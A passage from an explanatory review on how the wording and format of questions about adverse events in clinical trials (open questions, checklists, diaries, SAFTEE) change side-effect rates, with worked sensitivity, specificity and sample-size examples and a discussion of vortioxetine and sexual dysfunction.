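| Vortioxetine 5 mg | 25.7% | −6.3 | 18.9% | +2.4 |
| Vortioxetine 10 mg | 35.3% | +3.3 | 21.7% | +5.2 |
| Vortioxetine 15 mg | 42.9% | +10.9 | 25.8% | +9.3 |
| Vortioxetine 20 mg | 46.1% | +14.1 | 31.7% | +15.2 |
| Duloxetine 60 mg | 48.2% | +16.2 | 27.4% | +10.9 |

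Counting only patients who met the threshold at a second visit halved the rate on placebo but hardly changed the excess over placebo at 20 mg. Many of the patients counted after meeting it at any one visit were probably near the threshold and had one bad week, which can happen as easily on placebo as on the drug.

These percentages are easy to misread because they cover only patients who started with normal sexual function. Carlat (2015), in *Treatment-Emergent Sexual Dysfunction in Seven Pooled Trials of Vortioxetine*, a reference table for psychiatrists, lists the 32% for placebo beside "n = 1088", which would imply about 350 people. The actual number was 99 of 309.

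The main purpose of the analysis was to test for non-inferiority, which means checking whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter, rather than a difference of zero as in an ordinary significance test. Jacobsen and colleagues set the limit at 10 percentage points. A dose passed if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its excess over placebo was below 10 points.

Only the 5 mg dose passed, with an excess of −4.6 points and an interval from −15.1 to 6.0. The 20 mg dose had an excess of 9.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 21.7. That result is consistent with no effect and with an effect twice the limit. The pass at 5 mg also depends on how a case is defined. When the researchers required two visits in a row to count a case, the interval for that dose reached 13.6, which is over the limit.

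The 9.9 is smaller than the 14.1 in the table because the researchers compared patients on the drug with placebo patients in the same trial, then averaged the results. Placebo rates varied from 25% to 47% between trials, and only three of the seven trials tested 20 mg, so subtracting the pooled placebo rate, as in the tables above, mixes the drug's effect with differences between trials. Comparing within trials makes little difference for men on 20 mg, whose excess on the label's definition falls from 15 points to 13.5 (interval −0.9 to 27.9). For women it falls from 14 points to 6.4 (−9.9 to 22.7), so the evidence that 20 mg affects them is much weaker than it appears from the label's percentages.

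Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that vortioxetine had "only minor effects" on sexual function and that rates of sexual dysfunction did not differ significantly from placebo. They also report a rate of 37.1% for all doses combined, against 32.0% on placebo, but the combined rate is lower than the rates at 15 and 20 mg because it includes the low doses. Among patients aged 50 or younger, the excess over placebo at 20 mg was statistically significant by both definitions, though the researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made.

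According to the NHS's *Revised SPCs*, a notice of changes to British product information, vortioxetine doses of 5 to 15 mg "showed no difference to placebo" in sexual dysfunction, while 20 mg was linked to an increase. The claim about the lower doses is too strong, because the 10 and 15 mg doses failed the test designed to show that they were no worse than placebo. The safety committee of the European regulator, the EMA, judged a causal link between the drug and sexual dysfunction to be at least a reasonable possibility, which is the standard for an adverse reaction. It considered trials, published studies and reports from patients already using the drug, including 79 cases in which the problem eased after they stopped taking it.

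### Vortioxetine and duloxetine

Five of the seven trials also included duloxetine, an older antidepressant that acts on serotonin and noradrenaline, to check whether the trials could detect sexual side effects. If they had found no such effects from duloxetine, a reassuring result for vortioxetine would have meant little. They did detect them, with an excess over placebo of 15.0 points at any visit (interval 5.8 to 24.1).

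Duloxetine had a significantly higher rate of sexual problems than vortioxetine at 5 and 10 mg, but not at 15 or 20 mg. At 20 mg the estimated difference between the drugs was 0.2 points, with an interval of about 15 points either way. When the researchers required problems at two visits in a row, the rates for both drugs were 10.6 points above placebo. That difference was statistically significant for duloxetine and narrowly missed significance for vortioxetine, largely because more patients had taken duloxetine. This doesn't mean that one drug causes sexual problems and the other doesn't.

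The two drugs differ much more in the volunteered reports, which Jacobsen and colleagues collected from 14 short trials, including the seven that used the scale. Among men, 14.2% on duloxetine volunteered a sexual problem, compared with 4.9% on 20 mg of vortioxetine and 1.6% on placebo. Subtracting placebo leaves 12.6 points for duloxetine and 3.3 for vortioxetine, so duloxetine appears to cause nearly four times as many sexual problems. In the label's version of the scale count, the excess over placebo among men was 14.3 points for duloxetine and 13.5 for vortioxetine.

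The label's scale count leaves out men who already had sexual dysfunction, and they may explain part of the difference. If their problems got worse, they could volunteer a complaint but could not become new cases on the scale. In a separate analysis, Jacobsen and colleagues checked whether patients with existing dysfunction got worse on at least three of the five questions. Among the men, worsening was 19.4 points more common on duloxetine than on placebo (interval 5.0 to 33.8) and 4.5 points less common on 20 mg of vortioxetine (interval −19.1 to 10.0). Duloxetine may really have been the worse drug for these men.

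## A randomised test of three ways of asking

The two counts on the vortioxetine label cover different groups of patients, and patients in the Scandinavian trial heard the open question before the detailed ones, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the question. A better test randomly assigns each person only one form of the question. *Better ways to question patients about adverse medical events* (Bent, Padula and Avins, 2006) reports such a test.

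They ran it within an American trial of saw palmetto, a plant extract that some men take for an enlarged prostate. Before the trial proper began, all 214 men took a placebo for a month without knowing it. Each man then completed one of three forms. One asked "Did you have any significant medical problem since the last study visit?" Another asked whether he had "limited your usual daily activities for more than 1 day" because of a medical problem. The third asked "Since the last visit, have you experienced any of the following?" and listed 53 symptoms, grouped by part of the body. Allen and colleagues give the results in their 2018 review:

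| Form | Men | Men reporting a problem | Problems recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant medical problem | 70 | 10 (14%) | 11 |
| Limited daily activities | 70 | 9 (13%) | 14 |
| Checklist of 53 symptoms | 74 | 57 (77%) | 238 |

The share of men reporting a problem was between five and six times as high on the checklist as on the open forms. The checklist also produced 3.2 problems per man, 16 to 20 times as many as the open forms.

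A computer assigned the forms at random, so the three groups should have been in much the same health, and their characteristics at the start were similar. Nobody had taken saw palmetto, so it cannot have caused any of the 263 problems. The men were presumably reporting everyday ailments and symptoms of their prostate condition, and perhaps some nocebo effects, since they may have believed they were taking the real product. A study with no placebo group could have used the same checklist and found adverse events in 77% of men taking an inert pill.

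An older experiment with British medical students had a similar result. Students who received salt water instead of a drug described no unusual sensations when an observer asked an open question. When the observer asked about particular symptoms a few minutes later, they reported an average of one symptom each.

Naming the symptoms may not explain the whole gap between the saw palmetto forms, because the forms also differed in how serious a problem had to be to count. A man who had a mild headache could truthfully report no "significant medical problem" and still tick "headache" on a list, so the low rates on the open forms are not necessarily errors. The questions about daily activities and significant problems produced almost the same rates, although the first might have been expected to find fewer men. With 70 men in each group, the data are consistent with a difference of about ten percentage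 points either way.

The staff knew which form each man had completed, and an assistant entered the problems from the open forms under the checklist's headings. This could have affected the number of problems recorded, but it probably did not change how many men answered yes.

### Other comparisons between groups

Of the 33 studies that Allen and colleagues reviewed, 25 used more than one way of asking with the same people and eight compared separate groups. Five of the eight assigned people to groups at random or reported doing so. The saw palmetto study was the only one in which the reviewers were confident about both the random assignment and its concealment from staff.

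Three of the other randomised studies also gave the share of people who reported at least one problem. Ciccolunghi and Chaudri (1975) sent forms through the internal mail to employees of a research company in Switzerland. The forms had three blank lines for symptoms, ten blank lines, or a list of 38 symptoms. Borghi and colleagues (1984) gave Italian patients on blood-pressure drugs either a blank card or a list of 49 symptoms, in addition to the doctor's usual questions. Each patient took two drugs in turn. Spilker and Kessler (1987) asked staff and students of pharmacy in the United States to report symptoms from the past 72 hours, using either blank spaces or a list of 25 symptoms.

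| Comparison | Open question | Checklist | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bent, significant problem | 14% | 77% | 63 | 0.19 |
| Bent, limited activities | 13% | 77% | 64 | 0.17 |
| Ciccolunghi, three lines | 41% | 89% | 48 | 0.46 |
| Ciccolunghi, ten lines | 36% | 89% | 53 | 0.40 |
| Borghi, oxprenolol | 45% | 65% | 20 | 0.70 |
| Borghi, chlorthalidone | 57% | 69% | 13 | 0.82 |
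| Spilker | 80% | 93% | 12 | 0.87 |

The ratio in the last column is the share of people identified with the open question divided by the share identified with the checklist. Allen and colleagues give a range of 0.12 to 0.64 for these ratios, which is almost certainly a mistake. Cochrane's official summary of the review, *Questioning clinical trial participants about their health*, repeats it. In the reviewers' own tables, the ratios range from 0.17 to 0.87, while 0.12 and 0.64 are the smallest and largest *differences* between the shares, or 12 and 64 percentage points. Open questions still identified fewer people than checklists in every comparison, between about an eighth and five-sixths fewer.

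The gap was smallest in the pharmacy study, where both groups reported on the same three days and the open form did not ask for "significant" problems. This suggests that the word "significant" and the month-long recall period widened the gap in the saw palmetto study, although the two studies also had very different participants. The pharmacy gap was also small because 80% of the group given the blank form reported something, which left little room for the share to rise. The number of symptoms per person could still rise, and it roughly doubled, from 1.7 to 3.5.

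Extra space on the form didn't lead the Swiss employees to report more symptoms. Those with ten blank lines reported an average of 0.5, compared with 0.6 for those with three lines and five for those with the list. However, many employees never returned the form, and their reasons might have depended on which version they received.

A checklist may also discourage patients from mentioning anything that isn't on it. In a British arthritis trial by Huskisson and Wojtulewski (1974), some patients were asked only an open question about new symptoms, while others were asked the same question and then went through a list of 21 possible side effects. The patients given the list reported more of the listed symptoms but fewer unlisted ones. This is weak evidence, because the trial had only 60 patients and the two groups attended different centres with different staff. If the effect is real, it matters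 most for new drugs, because nobody yet knows which side effects to list.

### Asking the same people twice

When the same person answers both questions, researchers can see which symptoms that person left out of their first answer. In the saw palmetto study, researchers can't tell which of the men given open forms would have ticked a box on the checklist. Asking each patient both questions also requires fewer people, because each patient serves as their own comparison.

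In the largest study of this kind, a German trial of blood-pressure drugs with 5,559 patients, 13% reported a problem to the doctor and 50% reported one on a questionnaire afterwards. The researchers counted a problem mentioned to the doctor only if it matched an item on the questionnaire, which made the first figure lower. In an American trial of another blood-pressure drug, telephone interviewers asked an open question and then went through a checklist. Before anyone had taken the drug, 30% of patients reported something in reply to the open question and 91% did on the checklist, so the drug can't explain that gap either.

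A long enough checklist can lead everyone to report a problem. French researchers asked 203 people with Parkinson's disease whether they had noticed any unpleasant effects of their medicines in the past week, and 42% mentioned at least one. When they were then given a checklist, all 203 reported something on it. In a comparison group of people who had had a stroke, the figure rose from 10% to 90%. When nearly everyone reports at least one problem, that percentage is useless for comparing groups, so researchers have to compare particular symptoms or the number each person has.

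The French question also required patients to decide that a medicine was to blame. *Working towards consensus on methods used to elicit participant-reported safety data*, which reports the views of an expert panel on malaria trials, advises against such general questions. The panellists preferred to ask whether the participant had noticed any change or new complaint since the last visit, and they approved 39 of 44 proposed questions about specific symptoms. The panel gave its opinion on the questions but did not test which ones uncover more side effects.

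The choice of items matters as much as the decision to use a list. In the American study of 59 children on psychiatric drugs, clinicians began with general questions, which produced 48 adverse events. They then asked 18 questions about important known effects of the drugs, which added 16, and 24 questions about the body's systems, which added 129. The body-system questions produced two-thirds of the total even though they came last, after families had already reported whatever came to mind.

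The main weakness of asking people twice is that the first question primes the second. Someone who has just mentioned a headache is likely to mention it again, and someone who has started thinking about their health after an open question may remember more when given a checklist. Allen and colleagues still find such comparisons useful for measuring what two methods achieve together, compared with the first alone. In a Swedish trial, patients took a checklist and a rating scale home and could complete them in any order, so it is impossible to know which primed the other.

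The open question may also do worse because a checklist follows it. Jacobson and colleagues (1987) asked American psychiatric patients the same general questions, either alone or at the start of a longer interview. Patients named 1.6 times as many problems when the questions stood alone. Perhaps patients or interviewers made less effort when they knew more questions were coming.

The saw palmetto study avoids both problems, because no man saw a second form. Its large gap is good evidence that priming isn't the main reason checklists find more side effects.

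### No average and no true count

Allen and colleagues didn't combine the 33 studies into an average, because the studies measured different things. Some counted events and others counted people. Three reported only the extra events found by a later method. The arthritis trial combined frequency and severity into a single score, and a trial of a blood-pressure drug reported how far patients had moved a mark on a line. The checklists also varied widely in length and in the period they covered.

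Researchers still use a mix of methods to record side effects. *Development and feasibility testing of the taVNS adverse events questionnaire* examined studies of a device that stimulates a nerve through the skin of the ear. The 61 studies with enough detail used rating scales, questionnaires, open questions, diaries and patients' own reports, often in combination. Structured tools were most common when people received the stimulation only a few times, while studies lasting weeks or months relied mainly on passive methods.

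The 33 studies may also give too uniform a picture. The reviewers included only papers in English, and they suspect that researchers who found no difference between methods may not have reported it. Their electronic search returned almost 10,000 separate papers, but only 19 of the 33 studies were among them. They found the other 14 by other means, such as checking reference lists, so they may have missed more.

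A deeper problem is that none of the studies had a gold standard, an independent way to establish which symptoms people really had. In the saw palmetto study, the checklist may have reminded men of real symptoms or led some to tick boxes too readily. Allen and colleagues found no evidence that detailed questions produce false reports, but this is only slightly reassuring, because the studies couldn't have detected them without a gold standard.

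### A daily diary and a later checklist

According to Allen and colleagues, only two of the studies that asked people both ways went against the general pattern. The first, the Belgian blood-pressure trial by Hermans and colleagues (1994), is barely an exception. At the first assessment, 10% of patients reported a problem in reply to the open question and 19% on the checklist, a statistically significant difference. At the last, the rates were 26% and 31%, a difference in the same direction that could be due to chance. The checklist also had only six items, so it had little chance of picking up problems the open question missed.

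The second exception is more informative. In *The validity of a patient-reported adverse drug event questionnaire*, De Vries, Haaijer-Ruskamp and colleagues (2014) asked Dutch patients who took tablets for diabetes to keep a daily diary for three months. In it, the patients answered an open question about their symptoms and recorded whether they blamed a drug for them. The 78 patients then completed an online checklist, randomly assigned to cover either the last four weeks or the whole three months.

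The researchers treated the diary as the gold standard. Against it, the three-month checklist had a sensitivity of only 33% (95% confidence interval 21% to 47%), even though a report counted as a match if it fell in the same broad category of illness. Of the problems patients reported on the checklist, 51% also appeared in the diary. These percentages imply that the checklist recorded about two-thirds as many problems as the diary.

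The four-week checklist also had a sensitivity of 33%, but only 10% of the problems patients reported on it appeared in the diary. The checklist must therefore have recorded about three times as many problems as the diary. The interval for the sensitivity (4% to 78%) is what two matches out of six would give, so the numbers are evidently tiny. The unmatched reports may have been false, patients may have been reporting older complaints, or the list may have reminded them of symptoms they hadn't thought to write down. Treating the diary as the truth counts all of these as checklist errors.

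The diary therefore found more overall only over the longer period, and even then it missed about half of what the checklist recorded. Patients also answered the open question about ninety times and the checklist only once, so the diary's advantage may come from the daily routine rather than the open wording. An open question is much easier to answer about today than about the past month.

De Vries and colleagues note that long recall periods generally make answers less accurate. But several patients in their earlier work had found four weeks too short, and patients may need time to realise that a symptom could be a side effect. A short recall period can also miss problems that come and go. Denig and colleagues, who later used the same diaries to study how side effects develop, point out that some are brief while others persist throughout treatment. Patients completing a checklist after three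 months are more likely to have forgotten the brief ones.

Asking more often can raise the count even when the wording stays the same. *Developing a process for assessing the safety of a digital mental health intervention* describes a trial in which researchers go through a checklist with participants every fortnight, or every week with those at high risk. The researchers expect the weekly checks to produce more reports and plan to allow for this in their analysis. Otherwise, high-risk participants could appear to suffer more harm partly because researchers ask them twice as often.

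## How serious the extra reports are

The complaints patients volunteer are usually worse on average than those they report only when asked, but patients also leave out many severe ones. Researchers found this by grading each complaint and recording what the doctor did about it. The results partly support some of the African trial doctors, who suspected that a checklist adds little of value because an open question already brings out the symptoms that matter.

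### The two forms of SAFTEE

Much of the evidence comes from the Systematic Assessment for Treatment Emergent Events (SAFTEE), a structured interview that the US National Institute of Mental Health developed for trials of psychiatric drugs. Researchers in the field had given little thought to how they measured side effects, according to a 1980s project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants.

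The interview has a general form and a specific form. In the general form, the interviewer asks three open questions: whether the patient has had "any physical or health problems" in the past week, whether they have noticed any change in their physical appearance, and whether they have cut down on usual activities because they felt physically unwell. In the specific form, the interviewer asks the same three questions and then goes through 23 body systems one by one. Interviewers also grade how severe each problem is and how much it interferes with the patient's life.

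Jacobson and colleagues showed in 1987 that patients say more when the general questions stand alone. They also tried the general and specific forms of questioning on people with schizophrenia, depression, anxiety or insomnia. In a group of 106, patients reported 279 adverse events with the general form and 1,871 with the specific form, nearly seven times as many. The events reported with the general form were more severe on average.

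Comparisons of severity are less reliable than these counts. Allen and colleagues report that SAFTEE interviewers agreed well about adverse events overall, but poorly about individual events and their severity. The severity grades may also be biased, because interviewers may take a complaint more seriously when a patient volunteers it than when the patient only confirms it when asked.

### Stopping the drug or watching more closely

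*General versus systematic inquiry about emergent clinical events with SAFTEE* (Rabkin, Markowitz and colleagues, 1992) examined whether the specific form gives doctors useful information that the general form misses. The patients had bulimia, panic disorder or depression and were in drug trials, some on placebo. Staff interviewed them before treatment and again after four weeks. The researchers added 11 questions about the side effects of monoamine oxidase inhibitors, an older type of antidepressant. On average, patients reported five times as many events in response to the specific questions as to the general ones.

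Several results favour the open questions. The events patients reported in answer to them were more distressing and interfered more with daily life than those reported in answer to the specific questions. They also led doctors to suspend or stop the drug, whereas doctors typically responded to events from the specific questions by adjusting the dose or watching the patient more closely. All the events that led doctors to suspend or stop treatment occurred in patients on a drug rather than placebo, so the drugs had probably caused at least some of them.

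The events reported in answer to the open questions were worse on average, but the specific questions supplied 61% of the events that interviewers rated severe or very severe, and 65% of those that severely impaired the patient's functioning.

These findings are compatible because the specific questions produced so many more events. Suppose an open question brings out 10 complaints, of which 5 are severe, and a checklist adds another 90, of which 9 are severe. Half of the volunteered complaints are severe, compared with a tenth of those the checklist added. But the checklist still brings out more severe complaints than the open question, and a trial without it would have missed 9 of the 14.

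Rabkin's percentages fit the same pattern. If the specific questions produced five events for every volunteered one, and 61% of the severe events, then a volunteered event was about three times as likely to be severe as one found by asking. Researchers deciding which complaints to look at first should therefore start with the volunteered ones, but they also need the specific questions to count how many patients have a severe side effect.

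The general and specific questions contributed about equally to the events that needed some change in treatment, at 13% for the general questions and 11% for the specific ones. Allen and colleagues don't make clear whether these are percentages of patients or of events. They are probably percentages of patients, because the specific questions produced so many more events that 11% of them would far outnumber 13% of the events from the general questions.

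Rabkin and colleagues also found that no "medically serious" event was discovered through the specific questions alone. (A table in the review by Allen and colleagues reverses this finding.) In drug trials, "severe" means intense, while "serious" usually means that the event caused death, endangered life, put the patient in hospital or left a lasting disability. A migraine can be severe without being serious. The result is therefore consistent with the 61%, and it is reassuring about the outcomes that trial staff most need to catch.

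But the study was too small to rule out missed serious events. The researchers planned to assess 400 patients, according to Grantome's summary of the project. They ended up comparing severity in 180 patients and changes in treatment in 226. Even if one patient in 100 had a serious event and mentioned it only when asked, there would be about a one in ten chance that a group of 226 included no such patient.

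Rabkin and colleagues advise against using the specific form routinely in all trials because of the time and effort it takes. They prefer to treat it as a library from which researchers can choose the questions that suit their study. Their advice makes sense for a trial whose staff mainly need to know when to stop the drug. It is harder to defend for a trial that will supply a drug's published side-effect rates, since those rates would leave out most of the severe events.

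### Mood, thinking and sex

The researchers also checked which complaints patients were least likely to volunteer. Patients reported 23 kinds of event more than five times as often when asked the specific questions as when asked the general ones. None of the 23 was a sexual problem, so the researchers concluded that patients were no more reluctant to mention sexual problems than other complaints, such as trouble with mood or thinking.

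They attributed patients' failure to mention mood and thinking to the wording of the introduction, since all three general questions concern the body or physical health. This is a flaw in one set of questions, not in open questions generally. It still matters a good deal in psychiatric trials, because drugs that act on the brain can easily affect mood and concentration.

Patients may not have volunteered sexual problems freely, even though these didn't make the list. The specific questions increased the average number of events fivefold, so reports of sexual problems could have increased just as much without making the list. In the Scandinavian trial of SSRIs, direct questions increased the number of patients reporting a sexual problem sevenfold, which isn't very different. But Rabkin's patients were about as unlikely to volunteer problems that few people find embarrassing, so forgetting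 and misunderstanding the question may matter more than embarrassment.

### Children on psychiatric drugs

*Comparison of increasingly detailed elicitation methods for the assessment of adverse events* (Greenhill, Vitiello and colleagues, 2004), the American study of 59 children on psychiatric drugs, gives the clearest count of what a doctor would have missed. Most of the children were taking stimulants, SSRIs or both. Clinicians used an interview derived from SAFTEE, asked its three sets of questions in the order shown below, and counted each event only when it first came up. The numbers of events that led to clinical action come from a news report on PsychiatryOnline, and the numbers of moderate or severe events were calculated from percentages in the review by Allen and colleagues.

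| Questions | New events | Moderate or severe | Led to clinical action | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 48 | 26 (54%) | 15 (31%) | 4.3 minutes |
| Known drug effects | 16 | 12 (75%) | 2 (12%) | 4.2 minutes |
| Body systems | 129 | 48 (37%) | 19 (15%) | 15.5 minutes |

An event from the general questions was about twice as likely to lead to action as one from the body-system review. But the review produced so many events that it accounted for 19 of the 36 that led to action. If the clinicians had stopped after the general questions, they would have missed 21 of the 36, although those questions might have elicited more events if used alone, as they did in Jacobson's study.

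"Clinical action" includes stopping a drug, changing the dose, ordering a laboratory test, adding a medicine to counter the side effect, or just monitoring the child more closely. The 19 events from the body-system review may have led mostly to the milder responses, as similar events did in Rabkin's study. The review also found only six of the 17 severe events, and mainly added a large number of moderate ones.

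Three-quarters of the events from the questions about known drug effects were moderate or severe, yet only two of the 16 led to clinical action. Perhaps the clinicians expected these side effects and accepted them because the drug was working. A count of clinical actions measures what doctors think is worth treating, and patients may disagree. Allen and colleagues give the example of persistent nausea, which people with cancer find debilitating but clinicians consider less important.

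### Severe symptoms that patients left out

Sheftell and colleagues (2004) asked 415 people with migraine in the United States and Italy about triptans, drugs taken to stop a migraine attack. The patients first said whether they had side effects when they used the drug, and listed and graded any they had. They then went through a list of 49 possible effects. With the list, the share reporting at least one side effect rose from 28% to 60%.

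In this study, the side effects patients volunteered were no more severe than those they reported on the checklist. On the checklist, 31 people rated a side effect as severe that they had not mentioned shortly before, when they could write whatever they liked. They made up 7.5% of all the patients, or one in eight of those who reported anything on the checklist. This suggests that patients do not always mention severe side effects.

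Some of the 31 may have been reporting symptoms of their migraine rather than side effects of the drug. Migraine causes nausea and other unpleasant symptoms, and people take triptans while they have those symptoms. Someone who blamed the migraine for severe nausea might not mention it when asked about the drug's side effects, but then tick it on a list. The researchers' list also included a few symptoms that triptans weren't expected to cause.

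In other studies, open questions picked up more of the symptoms that troubled patients. In the telephone interviews with 92 Americans in a blood-pressure trial, patients had already volunteered the great majority of the symptoms that bothered them "a lot" or "extremely" before they saw or heard the checklist, and only 18% first came up on it. Downing, Rickels and Meyers (1970), an older American study of 123 people with anxiety or depression, had a result in between. Average intensity scores were high for 26 of the patients who reported side effects both when first asked and on the checklist, and for 12 of those who reported them only on the checklist. About a third of the people with intense side effects had not mentioned them at first.

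Patients may be better than clinicians at judging what they will later volunteer. People in the telephone study rated how much their symptoms bothered them, while clinicians rated severity in Rabkin's study, where the checklist supplied 61% of the severe events. A patient is likely to mention a daily nuisance, even if a doctor would call it moderate. But the studies differed in their drugs, illnesses and questions, so this is only one possible explanation for the gap between 18% and 61%.

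In six of the ten studies that Allen and colleagues compared, the events patients volunteered were worse on average than the ones they didn't. That doesn't mean a trial can safely ignore the events patients don't volunteer, because some people keep quiet even about things that bother them a great deal, like the patients on clomipramine who secretly cut their dose to relieve their sexual problems.

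### The price of asking more

Longer interviews take staff time, and someone has to grade and record every answer. The children's interview took 25 minutes on average, including 15 or 16 for the body-system review. Across 59 families, general questions took about 17 minutes for each event they identified that led to action, compared with 48 minutes for the body-system review and about two hours for the questions on known drug effects. The questions on known effects might look more efficient if they came first, since families had probably already mentioned some of those effects.

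Clinicians disliked the body-system review for reasons beyond its length and detail. Only 28% found it very useful, compared with 66% of parents. But according to PsychiatryOnline, only a third of unpaid parents gave positive ratings, much like the clinicians. Parents who spend half an hour on the review without payment may be a better guide to how families would react in ordinary care.

Greenhill thought the interview was impractical for general use without further work, because doctors often get less than 15 minutes with a patient. That objection is weaker in a clinical trial, where researchers can schedule longer visits. He thought the body-system review would be most useful when a drug is first tested. His group considered dropping the questions about known drug effects, cutting some of the body-system questions, and letting parents answer on a computer.

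Patients will tolerate a long form if they can complete it themselves. Most of the Dutch patients with diabetes who tried the 252-item online checklist found it easy to use and finished in less than an hour. This takes the patient's time instead of the clinician's, but someone still has to read the answers and decide which ones need attention.

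## When more reports do and do not reveal a drug's effect

Long checklists take up time, and they may also make the difference between drug and placebo harder to detect if they add many reports unrelated to the drug. But if patients leave out most of their side effects when asked an open question, there may be too few reports to show a difference.

### How wrong answers shrink the difference

The balance between these problems depends on each question's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with a symptom whom the question identifies, and specificity is the share of people without the symptom whom it correctly leaves out. With a specificity of 0.85, a trial would wrongly record the symptom in 15 of every 100 people who don't have it.

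The rate that a trial observes is a mixture of correct and false reports:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The "true rate" covers everyone with the symptom, including people who would have had it without the drug. If the question works equally well in both groups, subtracting the placebo rate from the drug rate gives a simpler formula:

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

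The part in brackets equals 1 for a perfect question and 0 for a coin toss. Any real question falls in between, so the trial will on average underestimate the drug's effect.

Suppose that a drug raises the rate of a symptom from 10% to 30%, and that an open question detects the symptom with a sensitivity of 0.15, close to the Scandinavian SSRI trial's figure of at most 14%, and a specificity of 0.99. On the drug, 4.5% of patients correctly report the symptom and 0.7% falsely report it, for a total of 5.2%. On placebo, 1.5% correctly report it and 0.9% falsely report it, for a total of 2.4%.

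Now suppose a checklist has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. On the drug, 27% of patients correctly report the symptom and 10.5% falsely report it, for a total of 37.5%. On placebo, 9% correctly report it and 13.5% falsely report it, for a total of 22.5%, so more than half of the placebo group's reports are false.

Switching from the open question to the checklist lowers the drug-to-placebo ratio from 2.2 to 1.7 but raises the difference from 2.8 percentage points to 15. The ratio depends on how many times more likely the question is to record people who have the symptom than people who don't, which is 15 times for the open question (15% against 1%) and six times for the checklist (90% against 15%). The difference depends on the gap between those percentages, which is 14 points for the open question and 75 for the checklist.

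The size of the difference largely determines how many patients a trial needs. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual two-sided 5% level, the trial would need about 730 patients per group with the open question and about 145 with the checklist. Dworkin, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*, give 300 to 800 patients as the typical size of a late-stage pain trial. A trial of that size would have enough patients for the checklist but not for the open question. With 145 patients per group, a trial using the open question would detect the side effect less than a quarter of the time, and readers could easily mistake a failure to detect it for evidence of safety.

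The checklist's advantage depends on its specificity. In the table below, its sensitivity stays at 0.90 while its specificity falls.

| Question | Drug | Placebo | Difference (points) | Ratio | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect question | 30% | 10% | 20 | 3.0 | 60 |
| Open question | 5.2% | 2.4% | 2.8 | 2.2 | 730 |
| Checklist, specificity 0.85 | 37.5% | 22.5% | 15 | 1.7 | 145 |
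| Checklist, specificity 0.70 | 48% | 36% | 12 | 1.3 | 265 |
| Checklist, specificity 0.50 | 62% | 54% | 8 | 1.1 | 600 |
| Checklist, specificity 0.30 | 76% | 72% | 4 | 1.1 | 1,900 |

At a specificity of 0.30, the checklist requires more patients than the open question, even though its difference of 4 points is larger than the open question's 2.8. A percentage near 75% varies more by chance from one sample of patients to the next than a percentage near 4%, so a larger difference can be harder to detect. With these numbers, the checklist loses its advantage when its specificity drops below about 0.46, which means that more than half of the people without the symptom report it.

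Neither method is much use for detecting a rare side effect. If the true rates were 3% and 1%, the trial would need about 25,000 patients per group with the open question and 9,600 per group with the better checklist.

### Counting anyone with any symptom

Few people would falsely report one particular symptom half the time. But trials often count everyone who reports at least one adverse event, so a long checklist can make the total very inaccurate even when each question is accurate. If each question on the 53-symptom saw palmetto checklist had a specificity of 0.97 and the errors were independent, only 20% of people with none of the symptoms would complete the list without a false report.

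Ailments that patients would have had without the drug can also make its effect harder to detect, even if everyone answers correctly. A trial needs about 140 patients in each group to detect a rise from 5% to 15% in the share of patients with a symptom, but about 390 to detect a rise from 50% to 60%. So if a drug causes a common symptom such as headache, the effect is harder to detect than if it causes the same number of cases of an uncommon one.

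The Swiss employees who received symptom forms in the internal mail provide a real example of a list that blurred a comparison, in this case between people who took medicines and people who did not. In Allen and colleagues' table, the share reporting at least one symptom was about 66 percentage points higher with the list than with the three-line form among people who took no medicine, but only about 26 points higher among those who did. The gap between the two groups was therefore about 40 points smaller on the list. (They write in their text that the list made no difference among people who took no medicine, which does not fit these figures.) The gap doesn't measure what the medicines did, since people who take them are often already ill.

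Comparing particular symptoms avoids much of this blurring but creates a different risk, because some of many comparisons will look significant by chance.

### Ratios and differences in the same trials

Errors affect the ratio and the difference differently, so the same trials can seem to favour either method. Wernicke and colleagues (2005) found this in three double-blind, placebo-controlled trials with about 650 patients. At least one trial was in children. Patients described their experiences in their own words and also completed a standard questionnaire with 24 to 47 items.

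Wernicke and colleagues compared the rates of 29 adverse events on the drug and on placebo, using both an open question and a questionnaire. The ratio of the drug rate to the placebo rate was higher with the open question for 22 of the 29 events, although most of the differences between the two methods were not statistically significant. But the difference between drug and placebo was statistically significant for nine events with the questionnaire, compared with five with the open question. The difference in percentage points was also larger with the questionnaire for most events.

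The invented example has the same pattern. Dividing its ratio of 2.2 by 1.7 gives 1.3, which favours the open question, but the checklist needs only a fifth as many patients. So the ratio is a poor guide to which method is more likely to detect a side effect.

A ratio from an open question can also rest on very few reports. With 145 patients in each group, about eight on the drug and three or four on placebo would mention the symptom. The ratio is 2.7 with three placebo reports and 2.0 with four, so one patient on placebo can change the result considerably.

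The questionnaires found nine significant events and the open question found five, which is a modest lead. Even if the drugs had no side effects, testing 29 events would produce one or two significant results by chance with either method. Wernicke and colleagues also compared only symptoms that both methods could record, so an unexpected side effect missing from the questionnaire could not count in favour of the open question.

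### Trials with conflicting results

Other trials have tested whether each method could distinguish one treatment from another. In the trials by Downing and colleagues, people with anxiety or depression took one of five drugs or a placebo. After four weeks, their doctors asked "How are you feeling?" and, if necessary, "How does the drug make you feel?" They then went through a list of 28 possible effects. Of the 123 patients, 45 reported a side effect in reply to the open questions and 65 did when asked about the effects on the list. Only the list showed a significantly higher rate of side effects on the drugs than on placebo.

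Downing and colleagues counted only symptoms that patients blamed on the drug. This may have helped the checklist by keeping unrelated complaints out of both groups, but it could also exclude real side effects that patients attributed to something else.

Nicholls and colleagues (1980) gave 24 British patients with high blood pressure two drugs in turn, labetalol and propranolol. Patients volunteered an average of 1.6 symptoms on labetalol and 1.5 on propranolol. On a questionnaire, they reported 5.4 and 3.6, a statistically significant difference. The questionnaire increased both the difference and the ratio between the drugs. It added 3.8 symptoms per patient on labetalol and 2.1 on propranolol, whereas everyday complaints alone should have added about the same number on both.

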